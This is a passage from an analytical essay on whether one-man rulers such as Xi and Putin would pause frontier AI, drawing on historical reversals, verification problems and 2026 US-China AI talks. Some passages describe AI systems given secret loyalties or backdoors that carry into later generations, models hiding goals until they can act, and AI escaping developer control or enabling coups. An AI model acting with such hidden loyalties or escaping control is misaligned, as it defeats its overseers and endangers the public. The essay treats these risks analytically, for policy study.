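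Military use is the most dangerous of these. According to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026), the Kremlin's April meeting was mainly about linking AI to national defence. In November Putin said that AI agents with access to data and systems could multiply people's mistakes as well as their abilities, and that malicious people could use them to do harm in military and security matters, as RT en Español's *La advertencia de Putin sobre la IA* (2026) reports. That description of the risk is sensible, but it is unclear whether the commission could act on it inside the armed forces. The decree refers to bringing AI into the economy, the social sphere and public administration, and the passage that TASS quotes does not mention defence, although the defence minister sits on the commission. The state that built Perimeter could connect AI to its early-warning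 or command systems without any outside body knowing.

Widespread adoption of AI is a slower danger, and Putin's targets encourage it. If regions compete to put AI agents into hospitals, power grids and public offices by 2030, a fault shared by those agents could do a great deal of damage even if no Russian model is close to the frontier. Russia could limit this risk with modest measures, such as requiring a person to approve certain actions in critical infrastructure, and Putin's proposal on agents would allow such a rule.

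He can also join international agreements or obstruct them. In October Putin said that countries should work out rules for AI in good time, in the interests of all humanity, and that a person must always make the final decision. Yet ten months earlier Russia had voted against the UN resolution on human control of nuclear command. In May 2026 he announced an international AI alliance. *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026) describes it as a union of leading business and scientific minds from several countries. Its members would develop AI together, and it doesn't commit Russia to any limit. Russia has no frontier AI developer, but as a permanent member of the UN Security Council it can veto binding measures there, including limits on frontier AI.

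### Is there independent safety research?

Russia has strong mathematicians and computer scientists, some of whom work on AI reliability. HSE University in Moscow reports that its researchers found a way to determine how robust deep learning models are, or how well they keep working when conditions change. The method, which the team applied to particle physics, is eight times faster than searching through every model. Such work could help engineers build safer systems, but it does not test whether a capable agent would deceive its operators or evade a shutdown.

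Other experts work closely with the security services. In June 2026 Alexander Zatsarinny, a chief researcher at a computing institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, spoke at the interior ministry's academy about the problems of introducing AI in security work. The outline of the talk, Zatsarinny (2026), *Научно-практические аспекты внедрения технологий искусственного интеллекта в сфере безопасности*, briefly introduces the institute, then covers how important the country's leadership considers AI and, later, American military initiatives. A specialist like this can tell officials that a system is unreliable, and they are likely to listen. But those officials are also the system's customers, and the public may never learn of the warning.

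HSE is a state university and the Academy's institutes depend on state money, so neither is independent enough to criticize the Kremlin freely. No prominent Russian scientist is publicly known to have warned Putin that people could lose control of AI, as Yao and Zeng have warned in China. Scientists may have warned him privately, as they did leaders in Soviet times. Russian scientists also have less to warn about at home, because the systems most likely to escape control are being built elsewhere. They can read about those systems in foreign research, as whoever told Putin about subliminal learning evidently did.

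## Would one leader find it easier to pause AI?

Russia has no frontier developer to stop, so the question matters most for China, where an order from Xi Jinping could halt companies that are only months behind the strongest American ones. A leader who decides alone can give such an order more easily than an elected government. We can be much less sure that the leader would want to.

### Why one leader might pause sooner

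A veto player is a person or body whose refusal can block a policy change. To halt frontier AI by law, the United States would need both houses of Congress and the president to agree, and companies could then challenge the law in court. A personalist regime may have only one veto player. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests without asking a legislature, while Congress took years to agree on similar limits.

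The leader also has power over the companies. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Beijing certainly could stop Chinese companies from publishing their models' weights, by law or by other means. Officials who allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 therefore cannot have thought the releases unacceptably dangerous. But blocking a release is easier than enforcing a full pause, because a release is public. To stop training, inspectors would have to monitor data centres, and the armed forces could keep training models in their own data centres for as long as the leader allowed it.

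A personalist leader also has good reason to fear anything that nobody commands. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian regimes keep people in line through loyalty and the threat of punishment, neither of which works on an autonomous AI agent. It predicts that these regimes' early efforts to align AI with their values will soon reach their limits. If AI brings growth, it may also leave the regime with many redundant and discontented citizens. The paper's argument is theoretical, and its point about control applies fully only to AI systems that resist correction, since developers can retrain or switch off other systems without threatening them.

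Chinese officials have begun to write about such systems. On 16 November 2026 an article in Qiushi, the party's theory journal, discussed an "intelligence explosion", a rapid spiral in AI's abilities. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the article warned AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

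### Why a leader might refuse

AI already helps authoritarian leaders control their subjects. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese government contracts with records of unrest since the early 2010s. It found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

Relying on AI for repression is a weaker reason to refuse a pause than it seems, because the systems used for it were far less advanced than today's frontier models. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that the features that help governments repress people do not depend on highly accurate or advanced AI, and that they occur under every kind of regime. A leader could pause work on the most capable models and still use AI surveillance cameras.

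Prestige and military power are harder to separate from frontier AI. During China's earlier push into AI, its leaders saw the technology mainly as a set of applications, such as computer vision for surveillance (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but they now have much larger ambitions for it. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says Xi sees AI as "the new internet", a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

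On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a letter proposing that the United States and China agree on a "speed limit" for AI, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI said they agreed with him. Two days later, China's foreign ministry responded with a charge of fear-mongering, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The same day, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. An elected president and the government of a party leader with hardly any checks on him thus gave much the same answer.

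Many Chinese commentators saw the proposal as a move by a competitor. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share listing, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before it called on laboratories to slow down or pause. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in December Chinese AI experts again rejected a slowdown, arguing that innovation should continue alongside safety measures.

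Amodei's proposal would bind his own company too, so the suspicion may be unfair. But he also wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. A leader in Beijing could expect an American company to ask for a slowdown whether or not the danger was real, and so would learn little about the danger from the request. A warning from a Chinese developer, such as MiniMax's report that its model could break out of a test environment, should be stronger evidence. The refusal did not rule out talks. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models.

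The last obstacle is that when one leader is personally responsible for every major policy, stopping a programme he has promoted for years can look like admitting a mistake. Three past reversals help show how much that matters.

### Three reversals

| Reversal | When | Apparent trigger | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya gives up its weapons programmes | Announced on 19 December 2003 | Sanctions, isolation and a failing nuclear programme | For good; Gaddafi kept to it until his fall in 2011 |
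| China restrains its technology companies | From November 2020 | A critical speech by Jack Ma, after years of growing worry about the companies | About 32 months, easing well before the end |
| China ends zero-COVID | Restrictions lifted on 8 December 2022 | The Omicron variant, the cost and protests | For good, after nearly three years of the policy |

Only Libya was clearly personalist at the time. China was a party regime in which Xi had already concentrated a great deal of power.

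Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in a joint statement with Britain and the United States, and agreed to limit the country's ballistic missiles to a range of 300 kilometres, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Bush administration officials credited the decision to their tough approach to the spread of weapons. But Libya had offered in the 1990s to discuss its weapons programme, and the talks that led to the deal began before the invasion of Iraq.

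Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, describes in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* how factions competed to influence Gaddafi. Radicals in the regime, groups in the military and officials who allegedly made money from black-market purchases wanted to keep the nuclear programme. Others wanted to end Libya's isolation, and they persuaded him that lifting sanctions on the oil industry would revive the economy. Although nobody could veto Gaddafi, the decision took most of a decade. Companies and ministries with a stake in AI could delay a pause in the same way.

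Gaddafi also gave up very little, because his nuclear programme was already collapsing part by part. Its last head and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam both told Braut-Hegghammer that it had been five years from the nuclear threshold, an estimate she considers clearly unrealistic. If Gaddafi believed it, he thought he was giving up much more than he was.

Libya sought a security guarantee and did not get one. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam said that one of his father's hardest considerations was that disarming might make it easier for Western powers to support an uprising against him. In 2011 NATO did support one, and rebels killed Gaddafi.

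Other leaders noticed what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, compared the West's inducements to "giving a child candy or chocolate", according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*. In 2016 North Korea's state news agency said that Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi could not escape destruction after giving up their nuclear programmes. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* concludes that authoritarian leaders may now have a personal interest in keeping their nuclear ambitions, because two dictators who ended such programmes lost their regimes and their lives.

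The lesson is weaker than these leaders make it sound. If the Libyan programme was as hopeless as Braut-Hegghammer found, keeping it would probably not have given Gaddafi a bomb by 2011. Leaders act on the lesson they believe, though, and one who thinks advanced AI deters attack could see a pause as repeating Gaddafi's mistake. But a pause need not repeat the riskiest part of what he did. Libya dismantled its programme and shipped the equipment abroad, while a country that paused AI could keep its chips, engineers and existing models.

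**The technology companies.** In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulation in a speech. In November, 48 hours before trading was to begin, regulators made Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group cancel what would have been the world's largest share listing. Later that month they summoned 27 internet companies and told them to correct alleged abuses, according to *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown* (Zhang 2023). An official told state media that Xi had ordered the antitrust regulators to do more in March 2021 and again in August, according to South China Morning Post's *China tech crackdown*. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares started trading in New York.

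In *Agility Over Stability* (2022), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains why the restraint came late and was then severe. China's top leaders are powerful generalists who depend on regulators for information. While the leaders were encouraging innovation, regulators avoided actions that might slow the industry and passed little bad news upwards. Companies lobbied, and censorship muffled the public's complaints. Once the leadership saw a crisis coming, it mobilised every agency at once, with no strong courts to restrain them. Zhang traces this style to Mao's guerrilla years and thinks Xi's centralisation has probably made it worse, so one-man rule is only part of the cause.

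If the same pattern holds for AI, Xi would be more likely to pause after a visible accident than after a warning, and the pause would be abrupt. That would be adequate for accidents that start small, but not if the first serious accident were itself the catastrophe.

The crackdown also depended on regulators who were ready to act. In 2018 China had merged its three antitrust enforcers into one agency and made the Cyberspace Administration the main authority on data security. Signals from top leaders produced little enforcement where several bodies still shared responsibility, as they did for the rights of platform workers. The laboratories that test frontier AI models still have no power to restrict them.

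By early 2023 the pressure had eased. Didi was taking new customers again after a fine of 8 billion yuan, and Ma's share of the votes in Ant was set to fall from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent, according to The Wire China's *China's Tech Rectification* (2023). A fine of nearly $1 billion on Ant that July seemed to mark the end of the crackdown.

China's campaign to discipline its own companies wiped out trillions of dollars in market value. It is the best evidence that the country's leadership will accept huge losses to discipline companies, but it is poor evidence that the leadership would hold back a strategic technology. Angela Zhang writes that the campaign gave the government leverage to push companies towards cutting-edge technology and away from foreign stock markets. Frontier AI is the kind of work the campaign was supposed to encourage.

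China's zero-COVID policy, which aimed to stamp out every outbreak, was a costly precaution. Xi kept it up for nearly three years, which suggests that he could also maintain a pause on AI once he had publicly committed himself to it.

Pei (2023) reconstructs the end of China's zero-Covid policy in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*. In March 2022, as the more infectious Omicron variant spread, Xi told the Politburo's standing committee that perseverance was victory. In May he called for a struggle against speech that questioned the policy. The party congress that gave him a third term closed on 22 October, and the committee relaxed some rules on 10 November. According to Nordin, in *China's Pandemic Shift*, a deadly fire in Xinjiang on 24 November then set off protests against lockdowns. A vice-premier hinted at a new policy on 30 November, and the restrictions ended on 8 December.

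Pei infers that Xi decided to end zero-Covid at an unannounced meeting on 27 November. The next day, the head of domestic security gathered his officials to carry out recent decisions by the party centre. On 2 December, a district committee in Hangzhou studied the "spirit" of an undated standing committee meeting. Pei thinks the failure to contain Omicron and the economic cost mattered more than the protests, which in his view mainly turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. In the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, Deng, a former editor at a party newspaper, gives the protests more weight.

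ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* relays a different account from Zhuoran Li, who argues that Beijing ended the policy by accident because its November instructions were vague enough for local officials to read them as permission to stop. If Li is right, a leader's restraint can collapse without any decision to end it. A pause on AI that relied on vague guidance to companies would have the same weakness.

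China prepared badly for the exit. Its health professionals had urged the government to get ready, but local officials did little. Pei explains that stocking fever medicine or adding hospital beds could have looked like doubt about the leader's policy. A leading government epidemiologist reportedly estimated that 80 percent of the population caught the virus between early December and mid-January. Officials in charge of AI could face a similar problem, because a ministry that rehearses switching systems off while Xi is pressing for rapid adoption may seem to doubt him.

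Xi ended zero-COVID without having to admit a mistake. On 8 January 2023 the government moved COVID-19 to a lower class of infectious disease and presented the end of the policy as the result of its success, according to The Diplomat's *China Exploiting the White Paper Protests to Revoke the Zero-COVID Policy* (2023). A leader who controls the media could likewise describe a pause on AI as a planned step towards safer technology. The political risk of changing course seems to have affected when Xi did it more than whether he did, since he relaxed nothing until the party congress was over. The next congress is due in the second half of 2027, and he might delay acting on an AI warning that arrived in the months before it.

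In all three cases, the leader was already under visible pressure from sanctions, a political challenge from a businessman, or a plainly failing policy. None of these leaders responded to an expert forecast of disaster by stopping a technology that was working well. All three also changed course, and leaders who considered a reversal but decided against it leave much less of a record.

### A rule for when a leader would pause

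The arguments for and against can go into one simple rule, which is the author's own and comes from no study. The leader pauses if

p × L > G

Here p is the leader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, L is how bad the catastrophe would be for the leader, and G is what the leader expects to gain by continuing. The leader pauses once p is higher than a threshold of G ÷ L. The threshold is 20 percent if the catastrophe seems five times as bad as the gain is good, and 5 percent if it seems twenty times as bad.

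L covers only what the leader minds losing. Egorov and Sonin mention Mao's Great Leap Forward among the disastrous decisions of autocrats. It led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people but did not bring down the regime. An AI accident that a leader expected to survive in office might count for little, while a smaller one that threatened his rule could count for a great deal. A leader who could lose his life along with his post has a very large L for anything that might topple him.

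The earlier example of one dangerous system in ten, with its able and mediocre advisers, supplies values for p.

| | Able adviser | Mediocre adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated danger after a warning | 50% | 14.3% |
| Estimated danger after an all-clear | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Leader with a 20% threshold | Pauses on a warning | Never pauses |
| Leader with a 5% threshold | Pauses on a warning | Always pauses |

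With an able adviser, both leaders do what the evidence suggests. With a mediocre one, the leader with the 20 percent threshold goes ahead even after a warning, and the leader with the 5 percent threshold pauses even after an all-clear. The mediocre adviser changes the decision only if the leader's threshold is between 6.9 and 14.3 percent. For the able adviser, the range is 1.2 to 50 percent.

A leader with poor advisers therefore acts on his temperament and what he already believed about AI, which does not always make him reckless. Suppose the leader with the 20 percent threshold had believed from the beginning that 30 percent of systems were dangerous. The mediocre adviser's warning would raise his estimate to 39 percent and an all-clear would lower it to 22 percent, so he would pause either way. Nobody else in a personalist regime can correct him if he is too cautious or too reckless.

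The rule also assumes that a pause removes the danger, which is untrue if other countries keep building. If a Chinese pause removed only half the danger because American companies continued, the 20 percent threshold would rise to 40 percent. An able adviser's warning would still meet it, but only just. The same problem applies to elected governments, and it may explain much of the agreement between Beijing and Washington in September 2026.

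### Machines that replace subordinates

Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay carrying out orders, and an able minister can join a rival. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence, because a leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to him alone. The study is mainly about how a small group could seize power, including in established democracies, but the same systems would also make it very hard for someone who already holds power to lose it.

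Escaping the loyalty–competence trade-off may be the strongest motive a personalist leader has to continue developing AI. A rival can tempt an able adviser by promising him a ministry, but such an offer would not work on a capable and obedient AI workforce. In the rule above, this makes G very large for a leader who fears his own generals, so a pause is less likely where power is most insecure.

A leader who relies on AI systems has to trust whoever builds them. Forethought warns that developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that they appear to serve the state while covertly serving someone else. The head of an AI company staffed mostly by AI could order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would then build it into its successors. Military robots with such loyalties could pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Researchers have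 already built small demonstrations of models that hide their goals until they can act on them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that an enemy could take over an automated army through backdoors, insiders or a cyber-attack, and would gain control of its weapons rather than just disable them.

A compromised model could be in every military unit at once, whereas a disloyal general commands one army group and has to persuade his officers. Even without a traitor, a system may seem loyal only while that suits goals its makers never intended. Forethought suggests that someone could use such systems to stage a successful coup and later lose power to them.

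All this depends on AI well beyond what existed when the study appeared in April 2025. The study assumes systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and robots that can replace soldiers. Of these capabilities, cyber offence has advanced fastest since then, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. No leader is publicly known to have delayed an AI project for fear of secret loyalties.

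A leader with this fear would be more likely to tighten his control over the developers than to pause. He could put loyal officials inside the companies, as insecure leaders put political officers in armies, or take the companies over. Forethought recommends that democracies use independent audits and buy critical systems from several suppliers, which would also protect a dictator. But auditing a frontier model for a hidden loyalty requires some of the most capable engineers in the country, and the leader would have to trust what they told him.

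## Can other states rely on an AI agreement made by one leader?

A pause in one country removes only part of the danger if laboratories elsewhere keep building, so a leader willing to stop will usually want others to stop too. Each side then has to judge whether the other will keep its word. When one person decides for the other side, that means judging what he wants now and what he or his successor will want in ten years.

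### Who makes a leader keep his word?

Political scientists have mostly studied this question through threats. A bluffing government can make the same threat of war as one that means it. In 1994 James Fearon proposed that public threats can be informative because of audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public threat or promise. A president who expects to lose votes by backing down has a reason not to bluff. For years scholars assumed that this gave democracies an advantage over every kind of dictatorship.

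Jessica Weeks thought that most dictators, too, have an audience that can punish them for not carrying out a threat. This audience can be a politburo or a junta rather than the public. Its members must be able to act together against the leader, and they must think worse of a broken threat than of no threat. The political system must also be stable enough for foreigners to see that the leader is at risk.

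Officials find it hard to unite against a leader because nobody wants to act alone. The men who removed Khrushchev in 1964 waited until they were sure of the KGB, the Central Committee and the regional party officials. Khrushchev did not control the secret police, so he did not find out in time. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards. In a personalist regime, the leader's own security service would probably hear of the plot, and plotters who owed him their careers might lose their posts if he fell.

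Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999, recording whether the target of each threat or attack responded with military action. A target that takes the threat seriously should be more likely to hold back. She adjusted for the two sides' relative power, the distance between them, their alliances and the issue in dispute.

| Government that started the dispute | Estimated chance that the target responded with force |
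|---|---|
| Democracy | About 27% |
| Party regime | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

By these estimates, a target is about 1.8 times as likely to resist a personalist leader as to resist a party regime. The gap remained when Weeks excluded countries that fought often, such as the Soviet Union, China, Iraq and North Korea. If China has moved from party rule towards rule by one man, its threats may have become less convincing even as its army has grown stronger.

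The test shows how targets reacted, though, not what they believed. Some may have fought back because a personalist leader had already attacked, or because they thought he had weakened his army to prevent a coup. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* reports that no study has directly tested whether audience costs vary with government type, because researchers have no measure of these costs that is independent of government type.

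In a 2014 article, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez argued that governments cooperate more easily when the leader is accountable to others, cannot change policy quickly and makes decisions openly. Party regimes have more of these features than personalist ones. In data from news reports on pairs of states between 1990 and 2004, party regimes tended to cooperate more than personalist regimes. The data include small friendly acts as well as major agreements, so the study is better evidence that regimes are willing to cooperate than that they keep burdensome agreements.

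Some terms of an AI agreement would be easy to break in secret. A leader who backs down from a threat does so in public, but a leader who allows a forbidden training run may do so with the knowledge of only a few insiders, who might approve. Politburo members who would punish a humiliating retreat have no obvious reason to punish a successful deception of a rival. Even in party regimes, audience costs should therefore protect a visible commitment, such as a ban on publishing model weights, better than one that can be broken in secret.

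A simple rule shows what has to replace them. A leader gains by cheating if

T > A + d × S

Suppose a leader would gain 10 from cheating on the agreement and lose 20 from the other side's response if it found out. If he would also lose 6 at home whether or not the other side found out, he will keep the agreement when the chance of detection is above 20 percent. If he would lose nothing at home, he will keep it only when that chance is above 50 percent. His partners therefore need inspectors more when he is less accountable at home.

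### Why could Iraq not prove that it had disarmed?

Inspectors can fail to confirm that a state has disarmed even when no weapons remain. After Saddam Hussein lost the war over Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council refused to end sanctions until Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. That summer the regime secretly destroyed much of what it had and kept poor records. It continued to deny that it had ever tried to make biological weapons. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes and was a son-in-law of Saddam, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a huge store of documents and blamed Kamel for hiding them.

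Braut-Hegghammer calls the regime's position the "cheater's dilemma". A government that has lied and now wants to comply can admit its lies, but this invites punishment and makes people wonder what else it has hidden. If it keeps quiet, it cannot account for the weapons it has destroyed.

A leader's past lies also make clean inspections less convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foreign governments think it 80 percent likely that a leader is hiding weapons, and that an inspection would miss hidden weapons 40 percent of the time. One clean inspection lowers their estimate only to 62 percent. If they had started at 20 percent, it would have lowered their estimate to 9 percent. Three clean inspections lower the 80 percent estimate to 20 percent, but only if each is an independent search. If the same officials choose which buildings the inspectors may enter, the second and third inspections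 add little.

Hussein's power over his officials made matters worse. When he told them to cooperate in late 2002, they had spent a decade learning to reveal nothing without permission, and they had good reason to wonder whether he meant it. Some hurried to clear away the last traces of old weapons programmes so that inspectors would find nothing suspicious. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, played intercepted Iraqi conversations to the Security Council as proof of concealment. Documents that American forces later captured suggest that at least some of this activity was a clumsy attempt to comply.

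Hussein had reasons to leave some doubt about whether Iraq still had banned weapons. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about looking weak to Iran than about the inspectors. Scholars disagree about how far he was deliberately bluffing. The United States had also weakened his incentive to remove that doubt in 1997, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. American-led forces invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

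Even a leader with unchecked power cannot make other states believe his officials. This would matter for an AI agreement because inspectors would depend heavily on engineers' accounts of what a system can do and what happened during training. Engineers who think the leader may later punish them for speaking frankly will say as little as possible, so inspectors will suspect their laboratory even if it has complied.

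Inspectors can verify some limits with less reliance on testimony. Large training runs take place in data centres full of specialised chips, and inspectors can count the chips and measure the electricity they use. It is much harder to establish whether a laboratory has deleted a finished model, because a copy fits on a few storage drives. Deletion also leaves no physical residue like that found in the ground where Iraq's army had destroyed chemical weapons.

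### What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI?

American and Chinese leaders have reached several understandings on AI since 2024, all of them short. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify this. About a year later, the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution making much the same demand, and China did not vote in favour. Neither government broke the Lima understanding by doing this, but their positions show how little it committed them to do next.

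Donald Trump, Biden's successor, met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it, which Liu calls a "mutually useful ambiguity". The White House listed practical gains, while Beijing promoted a doctrine about how the two powers should treat each other.

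The September summit in Washington produced the firmest text so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely. Both said they would open a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the "next" exchange due in November, which implies at least one earlier meeting. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though Huizhong Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* for the Associated Press that the Chinese statement was "light on details".

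The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. After the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) used "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's. An American announcement that Xi has agreed to something is therefore not enough to show how he understands it.

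That caution applies more strongly to the Shenzhen meeting itself, on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him wording the rule in several ways. Xinhua's account says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions.

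| Source of the wording | What humans must control |
|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Bessent on Shenzhen | "any military decisions" that AI makes |
| Bessent, same interview | "major military actions", which AI may not carry out autonomously |
| Bessent, same interview | The launch of any "major military operation" |
| Xinhua on Shenzhen | AI in general |

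A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles within seconds makes a military decision, so the broadest of Bessent's versions would require a person to approve each shot or at least supervise the system. The narrowest would let a commander launch an operation and then leave a swarm of drones to choose every target.

Neither government has published a text of the understanding on military decisions. Xi may have agreed to it and preferred not to announce it, as China seldom discusses its military plans in public. He may have made a general remark about human control that Bessent took as more specific. Or the leaders may have agreed on a principle and left its meaning to be settled later. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. Bessent was in a position to know what Trump believed he had agreed to, but as treasury secretary he had no authority over the military, and he was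 presenting the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither side had explained how it would work.

In trade talks between the same two leaders, China promised to buy 25 million tons of American soybeans and $17 billion of other farm goods. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that in September Bessent said Beijing was meeting the first pledge and lagging on the second. Nobody could give a similar progress report on keeping humans involved in military decisions. Xi's trade record also suggests that a leader's promise does not guarantee full delivery, although the officials who complained about shortfalls were American and had an interest in pressing for more.

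### How long does a leader's promise last?

The first argument for dealing directly with a leader like Xi is speed. He can bind his country as easily as he could order a pause, whereas an American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a binding treaty.

A leader without rivals can also stay in power for a long time. Xi has led China since 2012 and has dealt with three American presidents, while Biden left office two months after their Lima meeting. A foreign government may prefer to deal with one leader who remembers his promises rather than a series of leaders who campaign against one another's agreements. Gaddafi, who was far less constrained than Xi, never restarted the nuclear programme he gave up in 2003. He did hide chemical munitions from inspectors, which Libya's new government declared after his fall.

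But a leader who can make an agreement alone can drop it just as quickly. In Singapore in June 2018, Trump and Kim Jong Un signed a short statement in which Kim promised to work towards the complete denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula. The statement named the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, to lead follow-up talks with a senior North Korean official, but it set no dates and left the negotiators without an agreed definition of the goal. Trump and Kim's next summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without a deal, and North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons.

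Chinese officials treat the personal tie between Xi and Trump as the foundation of the China-U.S. relationship. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, counted three meetings and five phone calls between the two leaders since Trump's second term began, and described their exchanges as the relationship's most valuable strategic asset. That asset disappears when either man leaves power. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Xi, who turned 73 in June, has no declared successor.

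If a leader has a 5 percent chance each year of dying or losing power, he has about a 60 percent chance of still being in power after ten years (0.95^10). A limit on frontier AI might have to last that long or longer. A successor could keep the agreement, which is more likely under a disciplined party such as China's than it would have been in Gaddafi's Libya. But he could also review it, and might want to show that he was not bound by the old leader's choices. Khrushchev, for example, built much of his authority on rejecting Stalin's choices.

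Agreements that depend on one leader are worth making when even a short-lived promise is valuable, or when the promise starts something that others can continue. They are a poor basis for a long pause in AI development. A government that stopped its own laboratories because it trusted one leader would be exposed when he died, and would have little time to catch up if his successor had been building in secret.

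### What would make an agreement firmer?

A written text with definitions would be the easiest step. One sentence could replace Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen understanding by defining a "major" operation and stating when a person must approve it. Both armies could then train to the same rule, and a successor could see what he had inherited, though the text would not force either leader to comply. It would also reveal whether the leaders had agreed on anything. A leader who values ambiguity may resist for that reason, and so may his generals.

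Inspection is more useful for a pause than for a rule about military decisions. No inspector can watch a foreign command centre to see whether an officer judges a strike or just approves what the software recommends. Each side can publish its doctrine, describe its procedures and take part in joint exercises, but these show little about what it would do in wartime. Large data centres are easier to count and harder to hide. The American seismometers in Soviet Kazakhstan worked because a nuclear test shakes the ground whether or not the host government tells the truth. AI inspectors would want measurements that are just as independent of a government's statements, such as power use, before they relied on its word.

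Inspectors also need a leader who rewards disclosure, as Iraq's case shows. An agreement could let a laboratory report a past violation within a set period without losing the benefits of the deal. That would ease the cheater's dilemma, in which a state risks punishment for admitting past violations, but it would not protect an engineer who feared his own leader.

Someone has to be in charge of carrying out the terms. The September arrangements show signs of this. According to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), American officials announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met, which suggests that staff on at least one side had done some preparation. The paper argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis comes. Officials who have met several times can recognise an unusual message, and they can keep working while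 the leaders quarrel over chips or Taiwan.

A channel also needs someone who is allowed to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident could spread much faster. If a Chinese AI system escaped its developers' control and began attacking American networks, the Chinese officer on the line would have to confirm the failure, possibly before Xi knew about it. Since Xi has purged most of his high command, that officer might well wait for instructions. The leaders could reduce the risk of delay by agreeing in advance on a few facts that officers may share without asking permission, such as whether a system is theirs and whether they have tried to shut it down.

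## Do democracies escape the problem?

Donald Trump, unlike Xi, is an elected president, yet their governments responded in much the same way to the slowdown proposed in September 2026. Some of the comparative studies also suggest that elections matter less than constraints on the leader, since autocracies whose institutions could restrain the leader did about as well as democracies on military disputes and growth. If so, an elected leader whom nobody restrains should make some of the same mistakes as a personalist one.

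### Elected leaders with parties of their own

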